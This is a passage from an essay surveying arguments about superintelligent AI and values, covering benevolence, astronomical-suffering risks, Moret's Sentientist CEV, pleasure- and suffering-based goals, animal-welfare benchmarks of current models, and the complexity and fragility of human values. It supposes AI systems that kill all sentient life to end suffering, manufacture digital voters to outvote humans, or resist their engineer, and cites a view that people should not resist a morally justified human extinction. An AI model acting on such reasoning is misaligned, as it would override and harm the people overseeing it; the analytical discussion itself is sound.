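*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) responds to a talk in which Fox used the treatment of horses to show the limits of kindness that depends on usefulness. Cannon pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, which suggests that the strong can come to care about the weak without needing anything from them. Humans can, but people in the movement already had some sympathy for animals to build on, and an AI with a crude goal might have none. Cannon also doubted that an intelligence could last if it was too inflexible to respond to the pressures that made humans kinder. He still agreed with Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence appearing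 by itself.

Van Belle suggests a selfish motive for benevolence that would work even if humans had no power. A superintelligence may expect that something greater will one day replace it, and might treat humans well in the hope that its successor will treat it well. Van Belle calls this principle "recurprocity" and holds it with high confidence. But the motive depends on the example influencing the successor, and a superintelligence that builds its own successor could more reliably give it the right goals than set it an example.

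Van Belle proposes eight such principles, with confidence levels he calls subjective. He has no evidence to test the principles. He has high confidence that a sentient superintelligence would protect beings whose sentience is uncertain, and that it would preserve other species in case they have something it can't replace. But he is equally confident that it would put its own needs first, and that the moral views of superintelligences would vary more widely than those of humans, with the worst more malicious than people can imagine. He has low confidence that morality rises with sentience, or that an AI would feel any obligation to the species that made it. He also assumes from the start that the superintelligence has moral beliefs and acts on them, which might not be true of a paperclip maximizer.

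Even a benevolent superintelligence might not favour people. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, imagines one with a godlike ability to take the perspective of others. He argues that it would be no more likely to side with humans in particular than with one human race, and finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living in their present form. Dung says that in the extreme case where human extinction is the morally best outcome, people probably ought not to resist it.

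## The case that human values are too narrow to protect all sentient beings

Suppose developers build a first superintelligence that wants exactly what people want. People want cheap meat. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, often after a fraction of their natural lifespan, and kill more than 100 billion farmed fish. A superintelligence with human values might find this acceptable.

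Unlike a paperclip maximizer, most people give chickens some weight, but a small weight may not change the outcome. If shoppers would pay 5 cents to spare a chicken a miserable life, and sparing it would add a dollar to the bill, a machine that serves shoppers will leave the chicken in misery, just as it would if the shoppers didn't care. A superintelligence could probably make meat without animals, which would end this conflict, but people who think human values are too narrow worry more about conflicts that don't exist yet.

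### Risks of astronomical suffering

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is a risk of vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that nobody can confidently rule out AI futures with large amounts of suffering. It concludes that AI should matter as much to people who mainly want to reduce suffering as to those who mainly want the best possible future.

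In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret describes several ways such suffering could occur even if the AI did what humans wanted. People who love nature might have the AI spread wild animals to other planets, or a badly cleaned spaceship might carry microbes there that eventually evolve into animals. He thinks suffering may well outweigh pleasure in most wild animals' lives, so spreading nature could increase suffering. The AI might also fill its own software with small programs that can suffer, because suffering is useful for controlling behaviour, as it was in evolution. And it might run detailed simulations of human history or ecosystems, for research or entertainment, that contain suffering minds.

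Moret thinks that if an AI neglected animals, digital minds and a group of humans equally, the animals and digital minds would be in more danger. Copying a digital mind would probably take far fewer resources than raising a person. Wild animals keep breeding and suffering even if nobody intervenes, whereas people would fight back, improve their conditions or stop having children. It may also be unclear whether an insect or a program is suffering, while a person can usually say so.

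### Sentientist CEV

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the wishes of living humans only. Moret proposes Sentientist CEV, which would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being the AI could affect, now or in the future. That means humans, farmed and wild animals, and any digital minds that can suffer. He would include anything with a more than negligible chance of being sentient, because even a small chance that an action will harm someone is a reason against it.

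The designers have to choose whose wishes the AI extrapolates, because it can't extrapolate any until it knows whose to use. Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. With enough reflection, men might decide that women's interests matter as much as their own. But they might not, and that possibility would be a poor reason for women to accept the arrangement. He thinks animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, because their interests would count only as far as humans cared about them after reflection.

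He argues that animals are worse off than the women in this example. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, and a man resembles a woman far more than he resembles a hen. A plan to extrapolate only men's wishes would also look much more dangerous if men had kept most women in cages and killed them before they grew up, which is roughly what humans do to farmed animals.

Moret argues that an AI could extrapolate a squirrel's values even though the squirrel can't reflect on them, since humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. In both cases the AI would improve only its model of the mind, and the actual squirrel or human would stay the same. He gives a similar answer to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who fears that CEV would replace people with upgraded versions of themselves. Every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad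 ones, and the extrapolation would start from there. Moret admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want beyond that.

It is hard to check what an animal would want on reflection. If an AI tells a person what they would want, they can sometimes hear the explanation and agree, which a squirrel cannot do. If the AI models a squirrel with language and moral theory added, the model's wishes may reflect the choices of the people who designed those additions more than anything in the squirrel. But the argument about s-risks needs only the simplest part of the extrapolation, which is that an animal in agony wants the agony to stop.

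Beings that don't exist yet need a separate rule. Let $S_t$ be the beings that exist at time $t$, and let $V_i(a)$ measure how well action $a$ serves the extrapolated wishes of being $i$. If agreement is treated as a simple sum, which is cruder than CEV, Moret's rule is to pick the action with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{i \in S_t} V_i(a)$$

After each action, the AI adds any new beings to the set and chooses again. Moret warns against summing over the beings who would exist after the action. Suppose one action leaves 8 billion people in peace and scores 1 for each of them. Another ruins their lives, scoring 0 for each, but creates a trillion digital minds that want only to have a certain number stored in memory, and it scores 1 for each of those minds. An AI that summed over everyone who would exist afterward would choose to ruin the people's lives, because that action scores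 a trillion and the other scores 8 billion. Under Moret's rule, the trillion minds have no say in whether they are created. The beings who do have a say would know that newcomers will count later, so Moret expects them to be careful about whom they create.

He thinks this would make s-risks from the AI's own actions almost impossible. If people had it fill a planet with wild animals, the animals' wishes would count as soon as the animals existed, and the AI would step in to stop their suffering. This depends on the AI recognizing which beings are sentient, and on how often it updates the set of beings whose wishes count. A mind that a simulation created and deleted between two updates could suffer without its wishes ever counting.

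### Objections to including every species

Animals may not need this protection, because reflective humans would care about them anyway. Moret reports that Yudkowsky takes this view, and that Russell makes the related point that people already care somewhat about animals and a less short-sighted machine would act on that concern more consistently. Russell also finds it hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do.

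The psychological evidence is mixed. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite studies in which most adults would save a human stranger before a chimpanzee even if the human was no more intelligent, which suggests that the preference doesn't rest only on intelligence. However, children between five and nine favour humans much less than adults do, so adults may have learned part of their bias, and reflection might undo it.

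CEV might also protect animals better than an ordinary vote would. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules favoured strong preferences and objections, so a minority horrified by factory farming might be able to stop it. But he soon gave those rules less weight, and Moret's comparison still applies, because few people would stake their safety on how another group's reflections turned out.

The opposite fear is that counting animals' wishes would do harm. Yudkowsky worries that other species' extrapolated wishes might lead to results humans wouldn't like, and a critic might add that many animals want to hunt. Moret replies that the prey's wishes would count too. He thinks the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, and in an s-risk enormous numbers of victims would have it.

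This answer works well for predators but less well for wishes that are merely strange, because sentientist CEV protects against agony better than it protects anything distinctively human. People kill more than twelve farmed fish a year for every human alive, so humans could be a small minority of the beings whose wishes count. If the fish's extrapolated wishes included a warm, shallow sea over most of the land, and the AI could arrange it without hurting anyone, there would be no victims' suffering to weigh against it.

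Including animals might also be unfair to people who don't want them included. Moret reports that Yudkowsky thinks programmers shouldn't be "jerks" and would be siding with the people who care most about animals if they included animals directly. Moret answers that Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI, even though they, like animals, have no power over the decision. Decision-makers a few centuries ago might have found it natural to leave out many powerless humans. Moret also rejects the argument that human-only CEV is simpler, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still.

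Moret takes the practical objections most seriously. If some of the people in charge strongly prefer human-only CEV, campaigning for a wider version could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. Getting the wider version slightly wrong could also be terrible. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering, while an AI indifferent to them would have less reason to create them. In the worst case, an error could reverse the goal, so that the AI worked to frustrate every sentient being's wishes.

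So he claims that it would be much better if developers could successfully build Sentientist CEV, but not that they should definitely try. He says this matters even if they have to settle for less, because people can't make a good compromise without knowing how much they are giving up. This conclusion is reasonable, but much weaker than his comparison with the men-only version suggests.

### Short goals about sentience

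Sentientist CEV requires an AI to model the minds of fish, so a developer in a hurry might prefer to write concern for sentient beings directly into the goal, in a few words.

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, told to maximise pleasure, filled the universe with tiny minds that feel pleasure. David Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) uses the word "utilitronium" for matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. Suppose a happy person weighs 70 kilograms and produces 1 unit of pleasure an hour, while the smallest blissful mind weighs a gram and produces 0.01 units. The matter in the person could make 70,000 of these minds, which would produce 700 units an hour, so the AI would take the person apart. The minds wouldn't need to do or understand anything. Pearce points out that completely uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligent action, because an agent has to feel better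 or worse about different things to respond to them.

The goal "maximise pleasure" also doesn't specify how to compare a few very intense experiences with many mild ones. Pearce suggests that the ecstasy of a mind the size of Jupiter might be worth more than a universe full of tiny pleasures, just as torturing one vast mind might be worse than a trillion separate pinpricks. A developer who wrote this goal would have to choose how many mild experiences equal one intense one, probably without realizing it.

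An AI whose only goal was to minimise suffering would have reason to kill every sentient being. Total suffering can't fall below zero, and it would be zero both in a world without sentient life and in one where everyone was alive and content. The goal doesn't favour either world once it exists, but the contented one would take longer to build. If redesigning every nervous system took a century and killing everything took a day, the century would contain far more suffering. Survivors might also suffer again, so killing everyone would be the surer way to keep suffering at zero. The AI might even travel to other planets to stop life from starting there.

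Pearce mentions a thought experiment about a button that would painlessly end all life. He fears that some compassionate people would press it, and he thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering could also be satisfied if biotechnology abolished it, as Pearce hopes it will. A human activist might prefer this out of affection for living beings, but a machine whose only goal was to reduce suffering would have no such affection.

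Having the AI maximize pleasure minus suffering doesn't solve the problem, because it would go back to making utilitronium instead of aiming for an empty universe.

Counting every mind equally sounds fairer because it lets each mind decide what is good for it, but software can copy itself. If 8 billion humans want to keep the Earth as it is, and an AI makes 10 billion copies of a program that wants to pave it, the humans would be outvoted. Moret's rule would stop an AI from creating voters to suit itself, but it wouldn't by itself stop a person from making a billion digital copies of themselves before the count began.

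Merging minds also causes problems. If two minds lose a vote when they merge, an AI could weaken its opponents by merging them. If they keep both votes, someone has to decide how many votes each mind gets. The number of minds isn't always obvious even in humans. After surgeons separate a patient's brain hemispheres, the patient might count as one mind or two.

A developer could weight minds by intelligence or depth of feeling instead of counting each one equally, so that splitting one mind into several would not increase its total weight. Humans often use this reasoning to rank themselves above chickens. Applied consistently, it would also rank a sufficiently advanced digital mind far above humans. Counting all minds above some threshold equally would avoid that, but it would encourage the AI to create as many minds as possible that barely meet the threshold.

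### Pearce's case for the wellbeing of all sentience

Pearce still thinks the wellbeing of all sentience is the right goal. In his view, a person whose hand is in a fire doesn't need a moral theory to pull it out, because the badness is part of the pain. Anyone who thinks another being's agony doesn't matter has failed to grasp what that agony is like, and so is ignorant of a fact about the world. A superintelligence that understood every point of view would know this fact, and would respond to all the suffering it could reach much as people respond when their own hand is burning.

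Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which someone who sees another person cut themselves may feel a stab of pain too. Someone with this condition would find it hard to hurt people. But they might also avoid hospitals to escape the pain, and a machine that felt everyone's pain could get relief by blocking the feeling or by killing those in pain. Pearce's answer is that the machine would grasp everyone's perspective impartially, including that of someone who wants to live. That requires it to give weight to what people want as well as to how they feel.

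The argument covers only minds that have experiences, and Pearce doubts that digital computers can have any. He suspects that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, and acknowledges that this is not a mainstream view. He accepts that a machine without experiences might turn the world into utilitronium, or into its opposite, "dolorium", with no idea of what it was doing. So even if he is right about minds that feel, his argument gives no reassurance about a first superintelligence that runs on ordinary chips. (If he is right about computers, it also removes the s-risks that involve suffering software.)

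Pearce expects benevolent superintelligence to come from people who edit their own genes, and considers present human nature a bigger threat to sentient life than runaway software. His practical aim is less extreme than maximizing pleasure. People's moods tend to return to a partly genetic set point, and he would raise it until the worst experiences felt better than today's best. Some things would still feel better than others, so people could still prefer Mozart to Morrissey. He thinks almost any ethical theory that doesn't insist on preserving involuntary suffering could accept this.

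Of the goals stated in terms of sentience, this is the most attractive, because it lets people keep their own preferences. But a machine could respect those preferences only if it knew what they were, so the goal is no longer short and needs something like value learning. Pearce also says an ideal superintelligence might have to take the harsher course of following classical utilitarianism and spreading utilitronium across the universe. He leaves open which arrangement of matter would be best.

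### How current AI models treat animals

Researchers have begun to measure how much weight AI models give to animals. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues built an early test, AnimalHarmBench, in 2025. According to Jotautaitė and colleagues, it used questions from Reddit and synthetic ones to see whether models' answers risked harm to animals. Another language model graded the answers.

Jotautaitė and colleagues built a test from 1,003 short statements, such as one by a speaker who loves a new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist (discriminating by species) and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labelled 86 percent of the statements speciesist but only 34 percent wrong. They labelled statements about using animals for fur wrong most often (49 percent) and those about meat least often (28 percent), a pattern similar to Western opinion. More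 capable models didn't consistently score higher. The test treats every statement as wrong, which many thoughtful people would dispute, so a low score is better evidence that a model agrees with ordinary opinion than that it has a defect.

They also gave seven models questions that psychologists had used with people. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more speciesist, American adults had averaged about 3.6 and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose between two sinking boats, they nearly always saved one human rather than as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults had shown.

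In a third task, which may explain the difference, a human and a chimpanzee both needed the only dose of a medicine. People favoured the human regardless of either one's mental abilities. The models showed no preference when those abilities were equal, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, though mentioning capacity in the question may have made it seem important. If so, this could benefit chimpanzees, but it is doubtful that humans could rely on the same principle in a world with more capable machines.

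A model's statements about animals may not predict its actions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Across 13 such scenarios, booking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine scored between 19 and 40 percent.

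The harmful option was always the closest match to the request, so a low score partly reflects doing what the customer asked. Nobody has yet tested human travel agents for comparison. When Brazilek and colleagues told the models that they worked for a company that valued people, animals and places, the models' scores rose by 48 percentage points on average. The models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They tended to do better on activities where welfare made up more of the public discussion, which suggests that they had learned the public's uneven concern along with its knowledge.

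*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to avoid driving over animals. Nine models each ran a pair of tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units from a tank of about 200. In one version, the instructions said that the crew's score depended partly on behaving as a moral agent, without saying what that meant, and the other version left this out. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal, for the eight models with comparable results in both versions.

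| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Most of them evidently knew that a moral agent would spare the animals, but they rarely acted on this unless the instructions mentioned morality. Their behavior also changed easily. Brazilek and colleagues found that adding a short list of notes on how the tractor worked, with no mention of animals, raised the rate of sparing animals from about 3 to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4 to 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

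All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are worth money to the farmer. A model that realized the animals were simulated could reasonably have ignored them. But the models were instructed to treat the work as real, and talk of a "game" in their reasoning didn't predict which models killed more.

Rules for AI have started to mention animals. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "risk to non-human welfare" among its systemic risks but doesn't require any particular test. Jotautaitė and colleagues complain that frameworks for AI fairness and safety otherwise deal almost entirely with humans.

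Developers could also train concern for animals into a model directly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They gave it 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and unfamiliar creatures, and another AI graded the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they considered the animals' interests. The model scored 77 percent. A version trained instead on compassionate questions and answers scored 40 percent, but it was also trained on far less text about compassion.

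In a related experiment, training on documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. So concern for animals doesn't have to come at people's expense, at least in a small model. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the documents' advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary training unrelated to animals, with the two versions at 52.2 and 51.7 percent. Commercial developers use much more ordinary training, so they would probably have to take deliberate steps to preserve the effect.

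## Are human values complex, and how exact must a copy be?

The length of a description and the accuracy a copy needs are separate matters, though people arguing about superintelligence often confuse the two. A bank card's PIN is only four digits long, but it is useless if one digit is wrong. A photograph of a forest takes millions of bytes to store, yet it still shows a forest if a twentieth of its pixels turn black. If human values are complex, developers can't write them down, and if they are fragile, a machine that learns them from people has to learn them almost perfectly.

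### Measuring complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A trillion digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can output it. The measure depends somewhat on the programming language. A commenter on the LessWrong post *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that solving a system of linear equations is a small project in Basic and a single line in Octave.

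Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, applies this measure to an AI's goals. It claims that an AI that had to act well without learning anything more from people would need a goal containing a lot of data. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this, because even if paperclip maximizers are possible, a good machine might still be easy to build if goodness had a short definition.

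The Arbital entry starts from the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, fairness, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues against shortening the list by treating some items only as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. Freedom usually makes people happier, but Arbital says this reasoning works only for small changes. A weak agent that wanted only happiness might give people a little more freedom, but a powerful one would have better methods, such as setting a huge number of brains to maximum pleasure. Anyone who dislikes that result must value something besides happiness.

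Arbital imagines programmers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the programmers correct it, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a perfect simulation. They say relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. None of their answers follows from the earlier ones, so each makes the description of worthwhile happiness longer.

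Factual reasoning seems different from moral reasoning, because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work on almost every factual question. The abilities people evolved for finding fruit and noticing plots against them later let them discover general relativity. If morality also rested on a few general principles, an AI that did well on a varied set of moral problems would probably do well on new ones, but success on even a hundred problems is much weaker evidence about the next one if morality has many independent parts.

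Arbital also offers a counting argument against short formulas. Suppose a full description of value takes 1,000 bytes. There are $256^{1000}$ strings of that length but only $256^{990}$ programs of 990 bytes, so at most about one string in $10^{24}$ can be shortened by ten bytes. But this shows only that a string picked at random is unlikely to have a shorter description, and human values were not picked at random. Tables of planetary positions fill many volumes, yet Newton's laws reproduce most of them from a few lines and some starting data. The counting argument is a reason to be sceptical of any particular formula, but human values could still turn out to have a short description.

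### The case for a short rule

Jeremy Bentham thought that everything good came down to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has tried to reduce human values to a drive to compress what the senses take in. Arbital counts both attempts as failures. A utilitarian can answer that human motives are complex but much of the complexity doesn't matter. Some people gamble compulsively, and someone with Tourette's syndrome may shout words they don't mean. A complete description of their brains would include these tendencies, but few people would want a superintelligence to treat them as values. People might discard a lot more if they thought about it for long enough. Someone who now cares about fairness, loyalty and purity might decide that the first two matter only because they prevent suffering, and that purity doesn't matter at all.

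Frankena's list is weak evidence that human values are complex, because it records what people value now. Supporting that claim requires evidence about what people would value after reflection, and there isn't much. Philosophers have argued about Bentham's rule for more than two centuries without agreeing on it or any other. This is some evidence that no short rule captures human values, but those philosophers had ordinary brains and lifespans, and many had little time to hear each other's arguments.

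A short rule might not help developers much unless they knew which rule was right. A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that what matters is whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to an exact goal in the near future, and thinks they obviously aren't. They wouldn't be ready even if everyone agreed that they wanted only diamonds. Another commenter replies that complexity would still matter for smaller jobs. If nobody can get an AI to paint every car pink without it filling other galaxies with pink cars, developers will be in trouble long before they have to decide humanity's future.

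Arbital concedes that a very short program might pick out human values by rerunning evolution until it produced a species like ours. The program would need an impractical amount of computing and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species, so Arbital considers only practical and acceptable methods when it calls human values complex. Its claim also excludes indirect instructions, such as coherent extrapolated volition, so the complexity of value is not an objection to value learning.

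### What human altruism is made of

Biologists have a fairly good account of how concern for others evolved. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative, even at a cost to the helper, when

$$rB > C$$

Here $C$ is the number of offspring the helper loses and $B$ is the number the relative gains. Their relatedness, $r$, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the relative gains 3. Genes that encourage the act tend to spread if the relative is a sibling, because $rB$ is 1.5, which is more than $C$, but they tend to die out if the relative is a cousin, because $rB$ is only 0.375. A cousin would have to gain more than 8 for $rB$ to exceed $C$.

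This can't explain help between people who aren't related, but Robert Trivers's 1971 theory of reciprocal altruism explains some of it. If a favour again takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, helping an unrelated neighbour benefits the helper on average if the chance of an equal favour in return is above one in three. The neighbours have to meet repeatedly and notice who cheats. Trivers suggested that gratitude, guilt and indignation evolved partly to manage these exchanges.

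Both rules fit on one line, but neither describes what people care about. Parents don't love an adopted child in proportion to its relatedness, and people leave tips in towns they will never visit again. Our ancestors evolved feelings that roughly followed the rules in the conditions they lived in, and people now act on those feelings even when doing so breaks the rules. A machine that maximized $rB - C$ would lack most of human kindness, even though it had copied the process that produced it.

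Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces values to the need of every living thing to keep itself going. Even a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison. An animal that spits out a bitter berry may avoid dying of it, so its sense of taste stands in for natural selection. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Each selector makes mistakes, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, and evolution kept adding more selectors, from pain and hormones to the ability to imagine being hurt by a thorn bush before stepping into it. They deal with different parts of a problem over different timescales, and Heylighen says they never combine into a single score.

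If this is right, a utility function is the wrong form for human values, however long it is. Heylighen also argues that nobody could compute a realistic utility function, because there are too many possible outcomes. Even a game of chess has around $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences of moves. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov by scoring positions numerically while searching only a small fraction of them. An agent can pursue a goal very effectively with rough estimates, so the argument doesn't rule out a powerful machine with a simple goal.

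Heylighen also reasons that natural selection made animals selfish, while AI has no drive to dominate because people select it for usefulness. That may be reassuring about rivalry and ambition, but AI systems also lack the evolutionary causes of kindness, since they have no siblings and no ancestors who depended on their neighbours. And Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist the engineer even without an evolved survival instinct.

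Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, are more optimistic that the inborn part is compact. They divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human thinking, and several thousand years of culture. The shared part includes attachment, anger, playfulness and distress at losing a companion, which neuroscientists have linked to particular brain systems. Thought and culture can build a great deal on these. People aren't born with views about inheritance, for example, but inheritance laws draw on attachment to children and anger at unfair treatment.

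They suggest giving an AI a rough model of mammalian values and letting it learn the rest by observing people, which should take fewer examples than starting from nothing. They also think some conflicts of values are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may just want something spicy and the second may want noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. If many disagreements are like this, people have fewer basic values than their stated preferences suggest.

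### The genome as a ceiling

The size of the genome limits how much information a baby can inherit through its DNA. Dynomight calculates that size in *How Much Information is in DNA?* One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, slightly more than a CD-ROM holds. People carry two sets, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little. The best compression programs that don't refer to other people's genomes shrink one set by about a quarter.

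Yudkowsky has used this limit since at least 1997, when he remarked that his hard drive held more data than the human genome in a mailing-list message titled *raw genome length not a good measure of organism complexity*. His later essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argues for a much lower ceiling of 25 megabytes. Copying errors affect about one base in 100 million each generation, and selection can remove only a limited number of them. He estimates that it can keep about 100 million bases meaningful, at 2 bits each. This figure is less certain than the 775 megabytes because it depends on the amount of selection. A LessWrong commenter notes that a lot of selection happens among sperm and egg cells, before conception.

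DNA also needs a cell to read it, and lizard DNA in a human egg would probably not produce a lizard. But a cell's general machinery doesn't favour one instinct over another. Another commenter in the same discussion describes an inborn circuit that makes a malnourished animal use less energy on keeping warm. Nothing about the chemistry of proteins makes this connection more likely than a useless one, such as getting goosebumps when hungry, so some of the DNA must specify it. The whole body has only about 25,000 genes, which limits how many of these connections DNA can specify.

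So the inborn part of human values has a size limit. That limit is small compared with the largest AI models, whose trained parameters can fill terabytes, but enormous compared with any definition of the good that a programmer would write by hand. If only a thousandth of Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes concerned values, that part would still take up 25,000 bytes, about as much as a 4,000-word document, and nobody can yet read it.

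The ceiling also doesn't apply to adult values, because the genome builds a brain that learns. A person can learn a religion, a profession's standards and the rules of their friendships, none of which is in their DNA. Developers may find this learned part easier to copy, since people have written much of it down. The inborn part, which is harder to find in books, helps determine what children learn from their surroundings. It is part of the reason most of them come to care when another child cries.

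### Losing one value

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future without a detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He expects such a future to be dull. But he would be happy with a future that looked unfamiliar, and thinks success would look like a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand.

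Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries with no consciousness to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He says that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. Arbital gives a numerical version of the same idea, in which an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define a good life might achieve none of the value instead of 95 percent.

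Some critics reply that any intelligent agent would need something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. Yudkowsky answers that it would explore only as much as exploring improved its results. An agent with a million meals to eat and 100 dishes to choose from can try each dish once and then eat its favourite for the remaining 999,900 meals. This answer works well in a stable world where the agent has learned whatever it needs. An agent with rivals who kept inventing things would have to keep exploring too, and its world might stay interesting for a very long time, but only while the competition lasted.

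The example also assumes that repeated bliss is nearly worthless. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure might think a universe filled with copies of one perfect experience was close to ideal. Most people probably value variety for its own sake, but they could still disagree about whether losing it would remove a tenth of the future's value or nearly all of it.

The economist Robin Hanson (2025) thinks this kind of argument proves too much. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Hanson summarizes the book, nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, so nobody can predict from its training what a powerful AI will want; and because minds that feel joy or embody anything of value are rare, the AI probably won't be one. Hanson objects that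 culture and selection will change our own descendants too, so by the same reasoning we would have to condemn them. He suspects that joy is common among minds, that we can learn something about what a mind will want from its training, and that people might keep influencing AIs for a long time.

The 2009 essay partly answers this by arguing that people can judge some changes by standards they already hold. When a society abolishes slavery because its members come to see that slaves suffer as they would, their existing values are guiding the change. Hanson could reply that a lot of cultural change has no such guide, and history gives him some support. A medieval monk would be shocked by modern Europe, but would still find people who love their children and look after the sick. However, those modern Europeans have almost the same inborn drives as the monk. History shows that human values can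 survive large changes in what people learn, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that never had those drives.

Commenters on a repost of Hanson's piece disagreed about whether the human taste for ice cream was predictable. Falk Lieder thought it was, because evolution builds crude detectors for useful things and new products can set them off. If he is right, developers might be able to predict where an AI's values will go wrong. Erich Grunewald doubted that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way.

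How exact a copy must be also depends on the kind of mistake in it. In the earlier four-goods example, leaving out one good destroyed all the value when value was a product, but getting the balance wrong can do much less damage. Suppose the value of a life is the product of its friendship, knowledge and health, and there are 90 units of resources to share among them. The best split is 30 each, for a value of 27,000.

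| Split of resources | Value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 27,000 | 100% |
| 33, 30, 27 | 26,730 | 99% |
| 44, 44, 2 | 3,872 | 14% |
| 45, 45, 0 | 0 | 0% |

A copy that gets the balance slightly wrong loses almost no value. So even if value is a product, a machine's values can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as they include every essential good and give none of them far too little weight. Machines that learn from large amounts of human behaviour seem more likely to get weights wrong than to miss something as prominent as friendship, but they could easily miss a good that people rarely mention because they have never had to do without it.

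### Value as a product of many factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a broader case for fragility. They ask how many of the futures in which humanity survives would be nearly as good as possible without a serious, coordinated effort to aim for the best. Their benchmark is the "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future is at least half as good as that. A future is half as good as the best if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best and extinction.

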